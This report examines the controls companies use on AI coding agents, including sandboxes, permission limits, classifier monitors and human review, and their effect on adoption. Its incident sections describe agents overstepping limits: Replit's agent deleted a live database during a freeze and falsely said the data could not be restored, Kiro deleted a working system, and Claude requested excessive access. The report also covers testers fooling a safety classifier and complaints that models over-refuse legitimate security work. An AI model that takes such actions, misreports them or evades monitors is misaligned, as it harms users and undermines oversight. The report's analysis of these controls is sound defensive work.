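A company that uses an AI agent has to decide what the agent may do without asking. How much controls slow the work depends mostly on how often a person has to respond. Fixed limits seldom interrupt anyone. Approving every step can take hours, and in a large test conducted for Anthropic it stopped few dangerous actions. But controls don't seem to be the main reason companies avoid AI. Most American businesses with no plans to use it say it doesn't apply to their work.

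The best figures on controls are for coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the agents, so they warrant some caution.

### Five common controls

Narrow permissions usually burden the user least. An agent that has to read a company's bills gets an account that can only read bills. Somebody has to set up this access for each task and can easily grant too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an employee asked Claude, the company's model, to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full control of the whole account, and an automatic check blocked it.

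A sandbox is an isolated working environment that restricts what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one in which the operating system lets the agent change files only in its working folder. The agent can connect to the internet only through a separate program outside the sandbox, which checks each site against an approved list. Both limits are necessary because an agent with open internet access could send out the user's secret keys, and an agent that could change any file could break out of the sandbox. The limits also apply to any program the agent starts, and they still hold if instructions hidden in a web page have hijacked the agent.

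Spending and action limits cap how much an agent can spend or do in total, so they interrupt nobody until the agent reaches them. Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking for manual approval once the automatic check has blocked it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. The exposure limit that Knight Capital never connected to its trading system would also have interrupted nobody until the system reached it.

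Logging records what the agent did but prevents nothing by itself, and somebody has to spend time reading the log. An opinion article in Observer argues that no agent should be able to alter the only authoritative record of its own actions. It cites Barings, the British bank that Nick Leeson brought down in 1995 with about £827 million of concealed losses. Leeson ran the bank's trading in Singapore and also controlled the office that recorded his trades.

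Human approval of each step costs most, because the agent stops until somebody answers.

### How much isolation saves

A sandbox reduces the number of approvals because most of an agent's work is harmless if it can't affect anything outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. A second AI model reviewed any action that would have gone outside the sandbox.

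| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no approval needed | 9,280 |
| Went outside after the second model approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With the second model, a person had three decisions to make instead of approving all 720 actions outside the sandbox. At ten seconds each, those 720 approvals would have taken two hours, plus the time the agent would have spent waiting for somebody to notice.

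Other companies report smaller reductions in interruptions from isolation alone. Anthropic says its sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. Haugland (2026) reports in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that at Cursor, another maker of coding tools, sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies count different things and their users do different work. Neither company says it assigned users to the sandbox at random, so some of each reduction could come from the kinds of task people run in it.

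Isolation also takes work to build and maintain. Cursor spent three months introducing its sandbox on three operating systems. Ordinary steps such as testing a program often need unexpected privileges, so a crude sandbox would have blocked them. The agents also tended to retry blocked commands unchanged until Cursor's engineers made the error messages explain which limit had stopped the command. Customers didn't have to do that work, but they still have some upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring and tasks that require network access break the isolation.

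### What people approve

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are for routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them for approval, so they evidently read some of its requests.

Anthropic tested more directly whether people pay attention to approval requests. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that checks whether an action is safe, blocked 89% of the same commands.

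The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they were probably less careful than an engineer at work would be. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. But the share of testers who caught the command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Boredom could explain that fall more easily than low stakes, which stayed the same throughout.

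In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. Each error usually led to one retry, in which the agent tried another way to do the job. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something in the session as consent. For instance, a user might have written "clean up the PR" without meaning that the agent could overwrite a project's history.

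A classifier is a weaker control on an agent's authority than a sandbox because, although it is separate from the agent, it depends on another model's judgement. Testers at OpenAI misled the company's classifier into approving commands. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn against relying completely on a classifier, and Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

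Many users avoid permission requests. About a quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's agent start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about running commands. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of staff had let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which lets it do almost anything. These customers disabled the control and lost its protection but kept the product, whereas the competitive argument assumes that customers who dislike a control will buy elsewhere.

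### Refusals that stop legitimate work

Some customers switch providers when they can't turn off a safeguard. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research arm, complains that AI models refuse to help analysts take apart malicious software or explain a known attack, because these requests resemble an attacker's. It calls the lost time a "safety penalty", which attackers avoid by choosing models that don't refuse.

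Talos's main example is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help with the forensic work, so staff switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model with fewer restrictions. The change delayed their response. Talos recommends that other companies keep a less restricted model in reserve and automatically send it any request the main model refuses.

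This is good evidence for the competitive argument, because a safeguard sent a legitimate customer to a rival. It is hard to say how often that happens, since Talos advises companies to measure their refusal rate but gives no rate itself. Talos is also part of Cisco, which sells security products. The refusal came from a guardrail inside the model, which the customer could not adjust. A sandbox around an analyst's agent would still have let the agent study the evidence.

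### More code than people can read

Companies also control agents by having people review the finished work. Programmers submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before the change is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

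Monthly output per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though AI may not account for all of the increase. The main estimate, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which estimate one average effect of adoption, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The exact effect remains uncertain because the company let developers decide when and how much to use AI.

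Review could not keep up.

| | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of reviews with a written human comment roughly halved while the total tripled, so the number of commented reviews rose by about two-thirds. People were doing more careful review, but output grew much faster. Many of the additional reviews were approvals without comment, which look a lot like the reflexive clicking in Anthropic's figures.

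Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly, and He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged into the shared code as "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85% according to a footnote. They caution that these measures miss many defects, and that a high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality once review has become lenient. The evidence against a sudden collapse in quality is stronger than the evidence against a slow decline.

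The company could have kept human review by accepting less output, but it let automated review replace it, as a firm under competitive pressure might be expected to do. Human review is especially vulnerable to that pressure because its cost grows with every change an agent produces, much as Waymo's bill for remote staff grows with its fleet. By contrast, a sandbox costs about the same to design however many changes the agent writes.

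*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in the code of 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and that rate held steady. The typical rate for AI-assisted changes was about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Review fell most clearly for what the study calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. The share of their changes that people reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% counting only projects that were active throughout. This is a correlation, and fleet operators already had less of their work reviewed before agents were common.

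### Two agents with too much access

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything during a freeze. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but he found that he could.

The freeze was an instruction to the agent that nothing outside the agent enforced. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it touch their code. Users lose little from separate databases, because an unfinished application can usually run on test data.

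The second failure occurred at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption there the previous December. Amazon's engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and it had chosen to delete and rebuild the system it was working on.

Amazon disputed this account. It said the interruption affected only the service customers use to track their cloud spending, and only in one region. It blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem. The engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon then required a colleague's review before anyone could access live systems.

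Amazon may well be right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, which is a reason to keep permissions narrow for people and AI agents alike. An engineer would probably have hesitated, though, before deleting a working system to fix it. The new review is another form of human approval, limited to a few important decisions, where a reviewer is more likely to pay attention than on the fiftieth routine request of the day.

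### Why companies stay away

The U.S. Census Bureau runs the largest American survey of business AI use, asking businesses whether they used AI "in any of their business functions" in the last two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, of which about 117,000 responded between November 2025 and February 2026, a response rate of around 10%. According to the abstract, 18% of firms used AI. Those firms employed 32% of workers, because large companies use AI more.

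Such figures depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a review of 16 surveys that put AI use at work in mid-2024 anywhere from about 5% to 40%. The Census question also covers any use of AI, including an employee's use of a chatbot, so its results are weak evidence about agents in particular.

The survey asked businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months for their reasons. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the answers for North Carolina, where rates of AI use are close to the national ones, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. The Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* reports 2025 figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, for a different group: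 firms with at least ten employees that had considered using AI. Respondents in both surveys could give more than one reason.

| Reason | North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI | EU firms that had considered AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable or not useful | 63% | 18% |
| Lack of knowledge or expertise | 22% | 70% |
| Privacy (or, in North Carolina, security) | 22% | 53% |
| Unclear legal consequences | Not reported | 54% |
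| Cost | 7% | Not reported |

The two columns probably don't contradict each other. A business that sees no use for AI would rarely have considered it, so the European figures leave out most such firms. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a euro-area study in which smaller firms were more likely to call AI irrelevant to them. Among firms that had not adopted AI or used it only sparingly, lack of skills was the most common barrier, ahead of privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems.

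Worries about privacy and security are as much a reason to want controls as a complaint about them. A company afraid that an agent will leak customer records might be willing to use one in a sandbox. The surveys don't show how many companies would, because they had no question about whether better controls would change respondents' minds.

The effect of regulation is harder to judge. More than half of the European firms in the table mentioned legal uncertainty, but Euronews (2026) puts the figure at 7.51%, apparently as a share of all businesses, so both numbers can be right. Being unsure what a rule allows is also different from finding it too strict. In Japan, robot makers and factories needed the labour ministry to explain what its rule allowed, and American device makers waited less once the FDA had published guidelines.

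Official German figures in Destatis' *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies, by employment size class* (2025) suggest that legal doubt affects large firms as well as small ones. In 2024, 58% of firms that had considered AI but weren't using it cited unclear law, and the share was the same among those with at least 250 employees. Lack of knowledge was the most common reason, at 71%. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* similarly argues that scarce capital and skills hold Europe back more than the EU's AI Act does. Adoption has still grown quickly. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023.

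### Do controls speed adoption?

Safety controls may affect adoption through how long they let an agent work unattended. A company can leave a sandboxed agent running overnight, but an agent that needs approval every few minutes stops when its user goes home. OpenAI says that Auto-review, which combines a sandbox with a second model, satisfied its security teams and now accounts for most of its staff's use of the Codex desktop app. Garner Health, a Claude customer, made Claude's automatic checks the default for all 550 employees.

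Anthropic reports that business users of its automatic checks complete about 25% more pull requests. This is only a correlation, since teams that were already productive may have adopted the new mode first. Pull requests also range from trivial to large. Among sessions from a group that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those checked automatically. This is also a correlation, because users chose their own mode.

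Most of these comparisons are also between a control that slows work a lot and one that slows it less. They show that replacing constant approvals with fixed limits and automatic checks probably increases output, but not that a limited agent gets more done than an unlimited one. OpenAI concedes that Auto-review is slower than giving Codex full access. The difference may be small, but a firm that never has an accident would do slightly better without the checks. Anthropic no longer charges most of its subscribers for the computing the classifier uses.

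Insurers and large customers could change that calculation. An Observer article says insurers made multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, a condition of cyberattack cover, and companies that wanted insurance then installed it. Insurers have begun offering cover for AI agents based on a standard called AIUC-1, which relies on independent audits and had input from companies including JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. The article also urges large buyers to demand test results from vendors, evidence after an incident and the right to suspend an agent.

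Such terms would work much like a common mandate for firms that need insurance or want to sell to a large bank, and careful vendors might win business from careless ones. But the article argues for these requirements without giving figures on how many companies face them or whether those companies use more agents as a result.

Insurers also need loss data to set a price. Banks have pooled anonymous records of their operational losses since 2002, and the database now holds more than a million events. Companies that use AI agents have no such database and no agreed definition of an incident, so an insurer can require a sandbox but has little evidence of how much the sandbox should lower the premium.
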